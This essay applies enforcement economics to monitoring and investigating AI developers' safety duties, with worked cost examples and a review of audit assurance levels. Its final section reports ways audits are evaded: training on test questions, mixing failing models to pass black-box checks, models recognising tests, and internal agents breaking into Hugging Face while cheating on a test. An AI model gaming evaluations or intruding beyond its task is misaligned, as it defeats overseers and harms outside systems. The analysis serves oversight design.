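# Combining monitoring and investigation to enforce safety obligations on AI developers

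## What monitoring and investigation are, and why enforcers need both

Monitoring and investigation are the two main ways a public authority finds out whether companies obey the rules. Monitoring is routine checking of companies, whether or not anybody suspects a violation. An investigation is a costly inquiry that the authority opens because some information points to a violation. Several American states now impose safety obligations on AI developers, and the agencies that enforce such obligations have limited staff and money to divide between the two.

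An official who reads every developer's published safety documents once a year is monitoring them, even though most of the companies have probably done nothing wrong. A colleague might spend months investigating whether one company released a model before finishing the safety tests it promised to run. She has to obtain internal messages, compare the dates of the test runs with the release date, and interview the engineers who were there.

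The information that set the colleague to work is called a lead. It can be an incident report, a complaint or a whistleblower's account. Some leads are false, meaning that they point to a developer that has complied, and the agency still pays for the inquiry. A lead usually gives some indication of how serious the suspected violation is, so an agency can investigate grave suspicions more often than trivial ones. It cannot do this with routine checks, because the official does not know beforehand what a check will find. *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) builds its economic analysis on this difference: only the rate of investigation can depend on the severity of the offence. An agency may still monitor some companies more often than others, for instance because they make riskier products.

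The two activities also differ in how long they take. At the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a typical compliance inspection takes one or a few days and a civil investigation takes several weeks, according to *Monitoring Compliance*, an EPA guide to the agency's methods. The guide's reasons to open an investigation include repeated complaints from citizens and referrals from other agencies. They also include inspections and record reviews that suggest serious or widespread violations, so monitoring also provides leads for investigators.

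### Telling the two apart

The trigger for a visit, rather than the inspector's job title, separates monitoring from investigation. Rogers explains in *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification* that the same consumer safety officers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carry out both. On a surveillance inspection, an officer makes a periodic visit to evaluate a firm's manufacturing practices. On a for-cause inspection, the officer visits because the agency, in the FDA's words, "has reason to believe that a facility has quality problems", or because someone has complained. The officer, the factory and many of the questions may be the same on both visits.

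The same test applies to less obvious cases. The FDA also inspects some firms before it approves a new product. These visits are monitoring, even though an application prompts each one, because applying for approval is no sign of wrongdoing. A follow-up visit to check whether a firm has corrected violations that inspectors found earlier is closer to investigation, because the firm's own record prompts it.

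Official and scholarly sources often don't clearly distinguish monitoring from investigation. The EPA classifies civil investigations as "compliance monitoring". Visscher, in *Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security*, uses "monitoring" for any observation of behaviour that establishes whether a party has followed the applicable norms, which covers both activities.

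An audit, which is an examination against stated criteria by a party independent of the developer, can be part of either monitoring or investigation. An audit that takes place every year is monitoring, and one that an agency orders after an accident is part of an investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mix of the two. It recommends periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, and automated checks of things that change quickly, such as how a model behaves for its users. It also recommends extra reviews after major events, such as new releases and serious incidents. A review after every release is monitoring, because companies release models in the ordinary course of business. A serious incident is a lead, so a review after one is part of an investigation.

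### The duties at stake

The safety obligations fall mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two law-firm summaries in the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, describe state laws that together contain most of the usual duties. A developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It must evaluate its models and publish a summary of the results. It must also secure its models, above all their weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Finally, it must report serious incidents to the authorities and must not make false statements about its compliance.

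A duty to answer officials' questions goes further than a ban on false statements. The EPA, for example, can issue information requests, which are enforceable written demands for facts and records.

An official at a desk can settle part of each duty from documents. The rest depends on what people inside the company did.

| Duty | What a document check can settle | What needs an inquiry into facts |
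|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Whether the framework is public, up to date and complete | Whether managers followed it when they released a model |
| Evaluate models | Whether a report appeared before release, with the required contents | Whether staff ran the tests as described and reported the bad results |
| Secure models | Whether written security rules exist | Whether the controls work and whether anyone has copied the weights |
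| Report incidents | Whether the reports that arrived are complete | Whether the company kept other incidents to itself |
| Answer officials truthfully | Whether an answer arrived and fits earlier statements | Whether the answer is true |

Enforcers may need to investigate even a missed deadline. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, so an official who suspects a report was late has to establish when somebody at the company first knew about the incident.

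Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes the precise conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, and that readers cannot tell from it whether the company softened or withheld unwelcome findings. Some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential. They propose giving independent auditors deep access to non-public material, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

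Such access lets an agency inquire into facts on a schedule, without any lead. EPA inspectors already do this to a modest extent when they take samples and interview employees on routine visits. Monitoring can therefore include establishing facts as well as reading documents, though staffing limits favor leaving most fact-finding to investigations. An agency that reconstructed every release decision at every developer every year would need a very large staff, and most of the work would confirm that nothing was wrong. Leads allow an agency to save the months-long reconstructions for companies where a violation is more likely.

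Relying on leads alone has the opposite weakness, because many violations produce none. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) observe that private lawsuits work well where victims know who injured them. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, but a skipped evaluation may have no victim for years, and outsiders have no way to notice it.

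The same survey gives the example of a substandard chemical storage tank that has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The state can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million simply for using it. Both rules give a risk-neutral owner (one who cares only about the average outcome) the same reason to buy a better tank, but an owner who could never pay $10 million may be able to pay $1 million. Most duties on AI developers resemble the $1 million fine in that they apply to the unsafe practice before any disaster, which matters when the harm could exceed what a company can pay. The difficulty is that a substandard tank doesn't draw attention to itself as a rupture does, so someone has to inspect it or an employee has to report it.

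### The basic deterrence model

The probability that somebody looks, and finds the violation, is one of the two numbers in the standard economic account of deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice in which people compare what they stand to gain with what they stand to lose. Polinsky and Shavell state the comparison in its simplest form. A firm violates the rule if

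g > p × f

where g is its gain from the violation, p is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction it, and f is the fine. The product p × f is the expected penalty.

Suppose a developer would save $2 million by skipping a required evaluation, and faces a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected penalty is 0.10 × $10 million = $1 million, so the developer skips the evaluation. The state can reverse that decision by raising the probability of a fine to 25 percent or the fine itself to $25 million. Either change brings the expected penalty to $2.5 million.

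They do not cost the agency the same amount. If there are ten such developers, and a check costs $200,000 and always exposes a violation, then checking each developer with a probability of 25 percent a year costs $500,000 a year on average. With the $25 million fine and a probability of 10 percent, the average cost is $200,000. A fine of $250 million would allow the agency to check each developer with a probability of 1 percent, which would average one check across the whole industry every ten years and cost $20,000 a year. The expected penalty would still be $2.5 million.

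Becker argued for high fines and rare checks. Detection uses up the time of inspectors, lawyers and judges, but a fine only moves money from one party to another, so society loses little by making it larger. If firms respond only to the expected penalty, the state can save money without weakening deterrence by cutting the probability of detection, p, and raising the fine, f, in proportion. Becker concluded that the state should push p "arbitrarily close to zero". He thought the same saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching so few offenders.

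Becker set no formal upper limit on the fine. Later economists capped it at the violator's wealth and advised setting the fine at that cap, then choosing the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best probability leaves the expected penalty somewhat below the harm from the violation. If the two were equal, the firms on the verge of violating would be those whose gain about equals the harm. Checking slightly less often would let a few of them violate, with almost no net loss to society, and would save the agency money. The law may also cap fines far below the violator's wealth. California's cap is $1 million per violation, so in the example above, a single fine would not outweigh the $2 million saving even if detection were certain.

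The advice also depends on how people feel about risk. Judges have long held that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders enjoy risk, and for such offenders cutting p towards zero is no longer the best policy. Polinsky and Shavell find that when violators dislike risk, the risk of a very large but very rare fine is itself a burden, so a fine below the maximum is generally better. This second objection is much weaker when the law punishes only those who fall short of a standard, as it does under most AI safety duties, because a firm can then avoid the risk by complying.

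It can do so only if enforcers make no mistakes. Let a be the chance that a guilty firm, once detected, escapes, and c the chance that an innocent firm under examination pays. A firm then violates if

g > (1 − a − c) × p × f

Wrongful fines weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do, because they shrink the difference between what violators and compliers expect to pay. With a at 20 percent and c at 10 percent, the expected penalty of $2.5 million in the example deters no better than $1.75 million would if there were no errors, and the developer goes back to skipping the evaluation. An agency's spending on deciding cases correctly therefore also deters violations.

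In Becker's essay, p rises with spending on police, courts and equipment. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that total spending determines a single probability of detection. A dollar spent on annual document reviews therefore enters the formula in the same way as a dollar spent reconstructing one suspected breach.

Polinsky and Shavell come closer to the distinction in an extension where detection, with probability p, leads to a separate stage of investigation and prosecution. That stage costs s and ends in a fine with probability q. Leaving aside the cost of collecting the fine, the best fine for a violation that causes harm h is h/(pq) + s/q. For a harm of $1 million, with p at 20 percent, q at 50 percent and s at $300,000, the fine is $10.6 million. On average, the violator then pays for the harm and for the cost of investigating and prosecuting the violation. But the formula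 takes p and q as given, and an agency could reach the same p in different ways. It could detect 20 percent of violations by checking a fifth of all developers each year, or by doing no routine checks and following up every lead, if one violation in five produced a lead. The expected penalty could be the same, but the cost, the number of false leads and the kinds of violation detected would differ.

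## How to divide a budget between monitoring and investigation

Economic models suggest that an agency should deter small violations by monitoring alone, and add investigations to deter serious ones. Mookherjee and Png derived this rule in 1992 from the premise that an agency can adjust investigations, but not routine checks, to the severity of an offence. Under their rule, fines for small violations rise with severity. Serious violations all carry the largest fine that the law or the violator's wealth allows, and the agency varies the share of suspected cases it investigates.

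The rule follows Becker's advice to set fines as high as possible only for large violations. It sets fines for small violations below the maximum because a single routine check can expose many kinds of violation, so an agency cannot cut back on checks for one kind alone.

### Why small violations should carry smaller fines

Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, distinguishes two kinds of enforcement effort. Specific effort catches people who commit one kind of harmful act. General effort raises the chance of catching anyone who commits any of a range of acts, as a police officer does on patrol. Polinsky and Shavell add the example of a tax auditor, who may find several different infractions in one return.

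Shavell finds that when all enforcement effort is specific to a type of act, the best sanction is extreme for every act under a wide range of assumptions. For example, an agency with a separate team for each safety duty could shrink the team that checks test records and raise the fine for bad records. This would save money, and the agency would still catch other violations as often as before.

General effort does not allow this. If one probability of detection, p, applies to all acts, Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for an act that causes harm h is

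f = h / p

until the fine reaches the most that the violator can pay. Suppose that p is 10 percent and that no firm can pay more than $50 million. An act that does $1 million of harm should then carry a fine of $10 million, and one that does $3 million of harm a fine of $30 million. All acts that do $5 million of harm or more carry the $50 million fine.

Suppose the state follows Becker, halves p to 5 percent, and doubles the fine for the $1 million act to $20 million. The expected penalty for that act is still $1 million. But an act that does $20 million of harm already carried the maximum fine, so its expected penalty falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and more firms will commit it. The extra harm may well exceed what the state saves on detection. The state therefore has to choose p based on the most harmful acts, and at that p a modest fine is enough to deter the minor ones.

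The state could still fine the minor act $50 million, but in this model that would be a mistake because it would also stop firms that gain more from the act than it harms others. This argument is weaker for AI safety duties, since lawmakers presumably want every developer to comply. But Polinsky and Shavell report that sanctions should also rise with harm when the law punishes only those who fall short of a standard.

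Monitoring is general enforcement in Shavell's sense, because an official who examines a developer's test records may find any of several violations, such as missing entries, a skipped evaluation or a concealed result. Investigation is closer to specific enforcement, because the agency chooses its cases by the violation it suspects. Under Mookherjee and Png's rule, fines are graduated where the agency relies on monitoring alone, and maximal where it can raise the chance of detection for one kind of violation separately.

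### A worked example

This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers and does not come from Mookherjee and Png. An agency oversees ten developers. In any year, a developer can gain €1 million by keeping incomplete test records, €20 million by skipping a required evaluation, or €200 million by concealing a dangerous test result that would have delayed a release. The maximum fine is €600 million, far above California's cap. A check costs €2 million and an investigation costs €10 million. The agency wants to deter all three violations as cheaply as possible.

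The arithmetic depends on several assumptions:

- Checks and investigations never miss a violation, and the agency never fines a developer that has complied.
- Developers are rational. They know the chances of detection, care only about the average outcome, and comply if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain.
- The agency keeps its promises. It announces how often it will check and investigate, and it does so even when it expects to find nothing.
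- Only concealment produces leads, and each lead shows what kind of violation it concerns.
- Checks fall at random, and a developer that has passed one needs no investigation that year.

With monitoring alone, the agency has to check often enough to deter concealment. The expected penalty, which is the monitoring rate multiplied by €600 million, has to reach €200 million, so the agency must check each developer with a probability of one-third a year. This costs 10 × 1/3 × €2 million, or about €6.7 million a year. At that rate, a €3 million fine is enough to deter incomplete records and a €60 million fine is enough to deter skipped evaluations.

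Leads allow the agency to check much less often. Suppose half of all concealments produce a lead, perhaps because an employee reports them. Routine checks then have to deter only violations other than concealment. At a monitoring rate of one in thirty, the expected penalty for skipping an evaluation is €20 million, which is just enough to deter it. The same rate deters incomplete records if the fine for them is €30 million. Monitoring then costs €0.67 million a year.

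These rare checks don't deter concealment, so investigations have to supply the rest of the deterrence. Let m be the monitoring rate, λ the share of concealments that produce a lead, and r the share of those leads that the agency investigates. The probability of catching a concealment is

m + (1 − m) × λ × r

The agency can catch a violation through a routine check or, if no check takes place, by receiving a lead and investigating it. The combined probability of these two routes has to reach one-third. If the chance of a routine check (m) is 3.3 percent and the chance of a lead (λ) is 50 percent, the agency has to investigate 62 percent of leads.

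The investigation rate would be lower for a less serious concealment. If a developer stood to gain €100 million from concealment, the total probability would only have to reach one-sixth, and the agency would need to investigate only 28 percent of such leads. The agency can therefore vary its investigation rate with severity while keeping the fine at its maximum.

According to Mookherjee and Png, an agency has to monitor if some degrees of the offence are not adequately reported or if investigation is too costly. In the example, the agency has to monitor because nobody reports incomplete records or skipped evaluations. If half of those violations also produced leads, the agency could stop routine checks. It would set every fine at €600 million and investigate 67 percent of the leads about concealment, 7 percent of those about skipped evaluations and 0.3 percent of those about records. All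 of its effort would then be specific, and every fine would be extreme, as in Shavell's analysis.

### What false leads cost

Every developer complies in this example, so every lead that reaches the agency is false. The agency still has to pay for the investigations, because the threat of investigation keeps developers from concealing results.

Suppose that a share φ of compliant developers each attract one false lead about concealment in a year. The agency investigates 62 percent of these leads, except where the developer has just passed a routine check, which works out at 60 percent of them. The average cost is 10 × φ × 0.60 × €10 million, or €60 million × φ. Adding the €0.67 million for monitoring gives the total cost of the mix:

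€0.67 million + €60 million × φ

Monitoring alone costs €6.67 million, so the mix is cheaper only if φ is below 10 percent. With ten developers, a φ of 10 percent means one false lead a year across the industry. The mix costs €3.7 million if φ is 5 percent, a little over half the cost of monitoring alone, and €12.7 million if φ is 20 percent, almost twice the cost.

The 10 percent threshold comes from comparing two ways to raise the chance of catching a concealment by one percentage point at one developer. The agency could make a check one percentage point more likely, which costs 1 percent of €2 million, or €20,000. Or it could investigate more leads. Since only half of concealments produce a lead, it would have to investigate an extra 2 percent of leads, at a cost of 0.02 × φ × €10 million, or €200,000 × φ. The two costs are equal when φ is 10 percent. More generally, investigation is the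 cheaper method if

φ / λ < cost of a check / cost of an investigation

The left side is the rate of leads against innocent developers divided by the rate of leads against guilty ones, so a higher value means poorer leads. A check costs a fifth as much as an investigation here, so guilty developers have to be more than five times as likely as innocent ones to attract a lead. If an investigation cost €20 million, they would have to be more than ten times as likely.

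Because these costs are constant, the best policy in the example is one of two extremes, depending on the quality of the leads. If leads are good enough, the agency should rely on investigations as much as it can and monitor only as much as the unreported violations require. Otherwise, it should monitor at 33 percent and investigate nothing. A real agency would probably shift more gradually, since it would follow up its most credible leads first and the later ones would be worse.

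An agency can also spend less on false leads by screening all leads before it investigates them. Suppose that a preliminary review costs €500,000 per lead and rules out half of the false leads without discarding any true ones. The average cost of following up a false lead then falls from €10 million to €5.5 million, and the mix of monitoring and investigation is cheaper than monitoring alone as long as φ is below 18 percent.

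The threshold would be lower if skipped evaluations also produced leads and the agency wanted to cut routine checks below 3.3 percent. Each check covers all three types of violation, so the agency would have to replace every check it dropped with investigations of both skipped evaluations and concealments. If half the cases of each produced a lead, cutting checks would save money only if false leads about the two together affected fewer than 10 percent of developers a year.

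False leads do even more harm if investigators sometimes reach the wrong conclusion. With φ at 10 percent, a compliant developer has a 6 percent chance of being under investigation in a given year. If 5 percent of those investigations ended in a wrongful €600 million fine, the average cost to each compliant developer would be €1.8 million a year. Polinsky and Shavell observe that compliant firms often far outnumber violators, so if firms dislike risk, the possibility of such errors can justify substantially lower fines. With lower fines, the agency would have to detect more violations. If the maximum fine were €400 million, it would have to check 5 percent of developers and investigate 95 percent of leads about concealment.

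### What happens when violations go unreported

Investigations can catch only violations that produce a lead. If 20 percent of concealments do so, an agency that investigates every lead must still raise its monitoring rate to 16.7 percent to reach the required one-third probability of catching a concealment. Monitoring at that rate catches one-sixth of concealments, and investigating leads catches a fifth of the remaining five-sixths, which is another sixth of the total.

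The table shows, for each level of reporting, the mix that relies most on investigation. The monitoring rate never falls below 3.3 percent, because the agency needs that much monitoring to deter skipped evaluations. The last column shows how common false leads can be before monitoring alone becomes cheaper.

| Concealments that produce a lead | Monitoring rate | Leads investigated | Annual cost of monitoring | Mix is cheaper if φ is below |
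|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3% | 62% | €0.67 million | 10% |
| 31% | 3.3% | 100% | €0.67 million | 6.2% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 100% | €3.33 million | 4% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 100% | €5.19 million | 2% |
| None | 33.3% | none | €6.67 million | – |

Reporting can fall from 50 percent to 31 percent before the agency needs more monitoring, because it can compensate by following up more of its leads. Below 31 percent, it is already following up every lead, so each further drop requires more monitoring.

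More monitoring also allows lower fines for the smaller violations. Raising the monitoring rate from 3.3 percent to 16.7 percent reduces the fine needed to deter incomplete records from €30 million to €6 million, and the fine needed to deter skipped evaluations from €600 million to €120 million. An agency that receives few leads about grave violations should therefore have a more graduated schedule of fines.

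Better reporting can save an agency a lot of money if it does not bring in too many false leads. Suppose that 20 percent of concealments produce a lead and φ is 2 percent. The mix then costs €5 million a year, of which €3.33 million is for monitoring. If a new reporting channel raised the share of concealments that produce a lead to 50 percent and left φ unchanged, the cost would fall to €1.9 million. But if the channel also raised φ to 7 percent, the cost would be €4.9 million, a saving of only €0.1 million.

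### When developers choose between violations

In the analysis so far, the fines deter every violation. In practice, some companies will commit violations no matter what the agency does, and it is better if they choose the less harmful one. Economists call an incentive to do so marginal deterrence.

Suppose that an agency relies on monitoring alone, at a rate of one-third, and fines every violation €600 million. The expected penalty for any violation is then €200 million. One developer is in such a hurry that it would gain €260 million by skipping all its safety tests and €230 million by skipping half of them. It skips them all, because after the expected penalty this leaves it €60 million better off, compared with €30 million for skipping half. If the agency cut the fine for skipping half the tests to €480 million, the expected penalty for doing so would fall to €160 million, and the developer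 would run half of its tests.

However, the lower fine also reduces the expected penalty for a second developer, from €200 million to €160 million. This developer would gain €180 million by skipping half its tests, so it complied before but no longer does.

Polinsky and Shavell explain why a lower fine for the minor act can still be worthwhile. If each person could commit only one kind of act, the best fine for the minor act would make its expected penalty equal to its harm. When people can choose between a minor and a serious act, the best fine for the minor act is lower. Reducing the fine slightly leads some people to commit the minor act instead of the serious one. This benefits society because even the maximal fine fails to deter some people who gain less from the serious act than the harm they cause. The reduction also leads a few people who would otherwise have obeyed the law to commit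 the minor act, but their gains are about equal to the harm, so society loses almost nothing.

*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994) extends this reasoning to people who choose how far to take a harmful activity. The agency monitors all levels of the activity at the same rate, but can prosecute and punish some levels more often or more heavily than others. Mookherjee and Png conclude that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For example, if each gallon of waste a factory dumps causes $100 of harm, the expected fine at low levels of dumping should rise by less than $100 with each extra gallon. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

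An AI regulator that took this advice might impose no penalty for an incident report that arrived a day late and only a small fine for one that arrived a week late. A company that had missed the deadline would then still have a reason to file the report.

An agency can also create marginal deterrence by making detection more likely for more serious violations. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police who put more resources into catching kidnappers who kill their victims than into catching other kidnappers. In the hurried developer's case, the agency could leave both fines at €600 million and investigate leads about developers that skip all their tests. If half of such violations produced a lead, investigating 20 percent of the leads would raise the chance of detection from 33 percent to 40 percent, and the expected penalty from €200 million to €240 million. The hurried developer would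 then expect a net gain of €20 million from skipping all its tests and €30 million from skipping half, so it would skip only half. The developer that stood to gain €180 million from skipping half its tests would still comply.

Whether fines need to differ between acts thus depends on whether the agency can vary the chance of detection for each one. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell, 1989) finds that steeper gradations in sanctions are useful when general enforcement makes every act equally likely to be detected, but that the best sanctions are equal when the agency can direct its effort at each act separately. *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* (Wilde, 1992) likewise finds that graded sanctions across crimes are useful only if the crimes share enforcement costs.

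Mookherjee and Png's 1992 rule uses both methods. In the three-violation example, the expected penalty is €1 million for incomplete records, €20 million for skipped evaluations and €200 million for concealment. The expected penalty is higher for skipped evaluations than for incomplete records only because the fine rises from €30 million to €600 million. The chance of detection is 3.3 percent for both. The fine cannot rise any further for concealment, so the chance of detection rises to 33 percent.

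### How the best mix changes when the assumptions fail

The case for investigation is stronger when checks miss some violations. If a check exposed only half the violations at a developer, monitoring alone would have to cover two-thirds of developers every year and would cost €13.3 million. The mix would need twice as many checks as before, but these would cost only €1.3 million. The mix would be cheaper as long as φ was below about 19 percent.

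Unsuccessful investigations have the opposite effect. Suppose that half of concealments produce a lead, but the agency can prove only half of the true cases it opens. Investigations can then catch at most 25 percent of concealments, and the agency has to raise its monitoring rate from 3.3 percent to 11 percent. An agency without the skills or legal powers to prove a case therefore needs to monitor more, even if it receives plenty of leads.

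Companies may also change how easy they are to inspect. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes 1994) models a firm that can choose how transparent its technology is to the regulator. More thorough inspections lead the firm to choose more transparent technology, but more frequent inspections may lead it to choose less transparent technology. Because the firm can respond this way, more frequent inspections or harsher penalties can make its environmental performance worse. Similarly, an AI developer that expected frequent but shallow checks could keep fewer records of how its staff ran evaluations. The figures above assume that a check is equally effective at any frequency, so they may overstate what an agency gains by checking more often. They also leave out the option of spending more on each check.

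The assumption that developers know the odds is hard to meet when checks are rare. At a monitoring rate of 3.3 percent, the agency makes one routine check every three years across all ten developers, so they would learn little about the rate from experience. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people respond to the probabilities and fines they perceive, which may differ from the true ones, and may take time to notice a change in enforcement. If developers believed that checks were half as likely as they were, the agency could restore deterrence for incomplete records by doubling the fine to €60 million. Skipped evaluations already carry the maximum fine, so for those the agency would have to double the number of checks or persuade developers that the true rate was higher than they thought.

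The example also treats each developer as a single decision-maker. Polinsky and Shavell note that a firm may be unable to stop its employees from breaking the law even by threatening to dismiss them, because an employee can lose only a limited amount. An engineer or manager who conceals a test result to protect their career may pay little attention to a fine on the company. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the threat of personal criminal liability may be useful in such cases.

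Finally, the agency has to keep paying for checks and investigations that find nothing because all the developers comply. An agency that cannot commit to this may cut back. In the model in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), raising the penalty only leads such an agency to monitor less, and violations stay as common as before.

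## Routine monitoring and audits of AI developers

A monitor can spend an afternoon reading an AI developer's published documents or keep a team inside the company for years. Routine checks therefore vary widely in price, and the cheap ones rarely expose the most harmful violations. The ten-developer example left out this variation by assuming that every routine check costs €2 million and never misses a violation.

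### What each kind of check can reveal

Reading published safety frameworks and model reports takes little effort. It shows whether the documents are on time and complete, and it can reveal contradictions between them, such as when a company promises in its framework to test a model's cyberattack skills but gives no result in the model report. It cannot reveal information that the company left out. Brundage and colleagues add that companies' frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards, so an official has few specific claims to verify.

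An official can learn more by asking every developer the same questions. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry that would do this. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used to train their most advanced models, which tests they ran, and what they know about the models' capabilities and risks. The registry would not require any particular test, but developers would face penalties for fraudulent or incomplete answers. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so they would do some of the monitoring.

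Officials could use these answers to compare companies. If one developer reported a dangerous capability, officials could ask why another had never tested for it. A developer that lied convincingly would still pass, but its answer would give a later investigator a specific claim to disprove.

A company's test results show which risks its staff looked for and how its models scored. An auditor has to repeat some of the tests to find out whether the staff ran them as described. This can expose invented results and cherry-picking, but only in the tests the auditor repeats.

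Interviews can show how a company makes decisions in practice. An engineer might say that managers routinely waive a step on the release checklist. But interviews work only if staff feel free to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

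Auditors can use logs even when nobody is willing to talk. An auditor who compares a company's use of computing power with its known training runs may discover a model that the company never disclosed. However, this accounting is technically difficult, it can miss small training runs, and someone who controls the logging system may be able to alter the records.

An auditor with direct access to a model can test it without relying on the company's results. Black-box access only lets the auditor send prompts and read the model's answers. This can reveal weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities that standard methods elicit, but it can miss capabilities that take more skill to elicit. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and modify the model's internals. Auditors may also need a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Even thorough testing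 of a model does not show whether managers followed the company's release rules.

Security requires separate checks. Some leading developers already hire conventional security auditors, but Brundage and colleagues report that audits of the protections around model weights are far less developed. A company might therefore pass an audit of its public service while its stored weights remain exposed.

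### Four levels of assurance

Auditors combine these checks, and readers of an audit need to know how much confidence the combination justifies. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, including cost figures that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
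|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
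| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

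An AAL-1 auditor might conclude only that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat the company's own evaluations and confirm that it followed its release rules for a particular model. This would expose many skipped evaluations, but probably not a long-running effort to conceal results. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations of deep distrust, such as when auditors check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

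The case for investigating leads about concealment is stronger when deep audits cost more. If an audit that could expose concealment cost €5 million instead of €2 million, monitoring alone would cost the agency in the example €16.7 million a year. Adding investigations would save money as long as false leads affected fewer than 25 percent of compliant developers a year, compared with 10 percent at the lower price.

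By late 2026, some outside evaluators had more access than AAL-1 requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

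METR's access resembles AAL-3 in some respects, but AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six is too small to audit a frontier developer, because it would spend most of its time keeping up with the developer's internal documents.

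### How routine checks fail

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view auditors' questions or train on them without consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions to detect later whether a developer has trained a model on them.

Technology can make such promises less important. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit where Brundage works. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. The encrypted test questions and model weights then went into the enclave. This kept the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from AVERI.

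Secret questions do not prevent every kind of gaming. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can sometimes pass a black-box test by mixing models that would each fail it. Suppose a model must refuse at least 70 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks and at least 70 percent of those for help with biological weapons. One model refuses 90 percent of the cyberattack requests but only 60 percent of the weapons requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. If the company picks one of the two at random to answer each request, the auditor sees a refusal rate of 75 percent in both categories, and the company passes.

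If the regulator rejected every result that a mixture of failing models might produce, it would also reject an honest company whose only model scored 75 percent in both categories. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can exclude all non-compliant companies and keep all compliant ones only if every mixture of failing results also fails. A checklist of separate requirements typically violates this condition, even if each requirement would be enforceable by itself.

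Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

Monitors who examine only released models miss the ones a company uses internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that an audit of the final model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

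Audits can also go out of date quickly. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models' weights almost every week. The periodic deep assessments that Brundage and colleagues recommend would happen only once or twice a year. At one update a week, a developer would change its model about 26 times between half-yearly assessments and about 13 times during a three-month audit.

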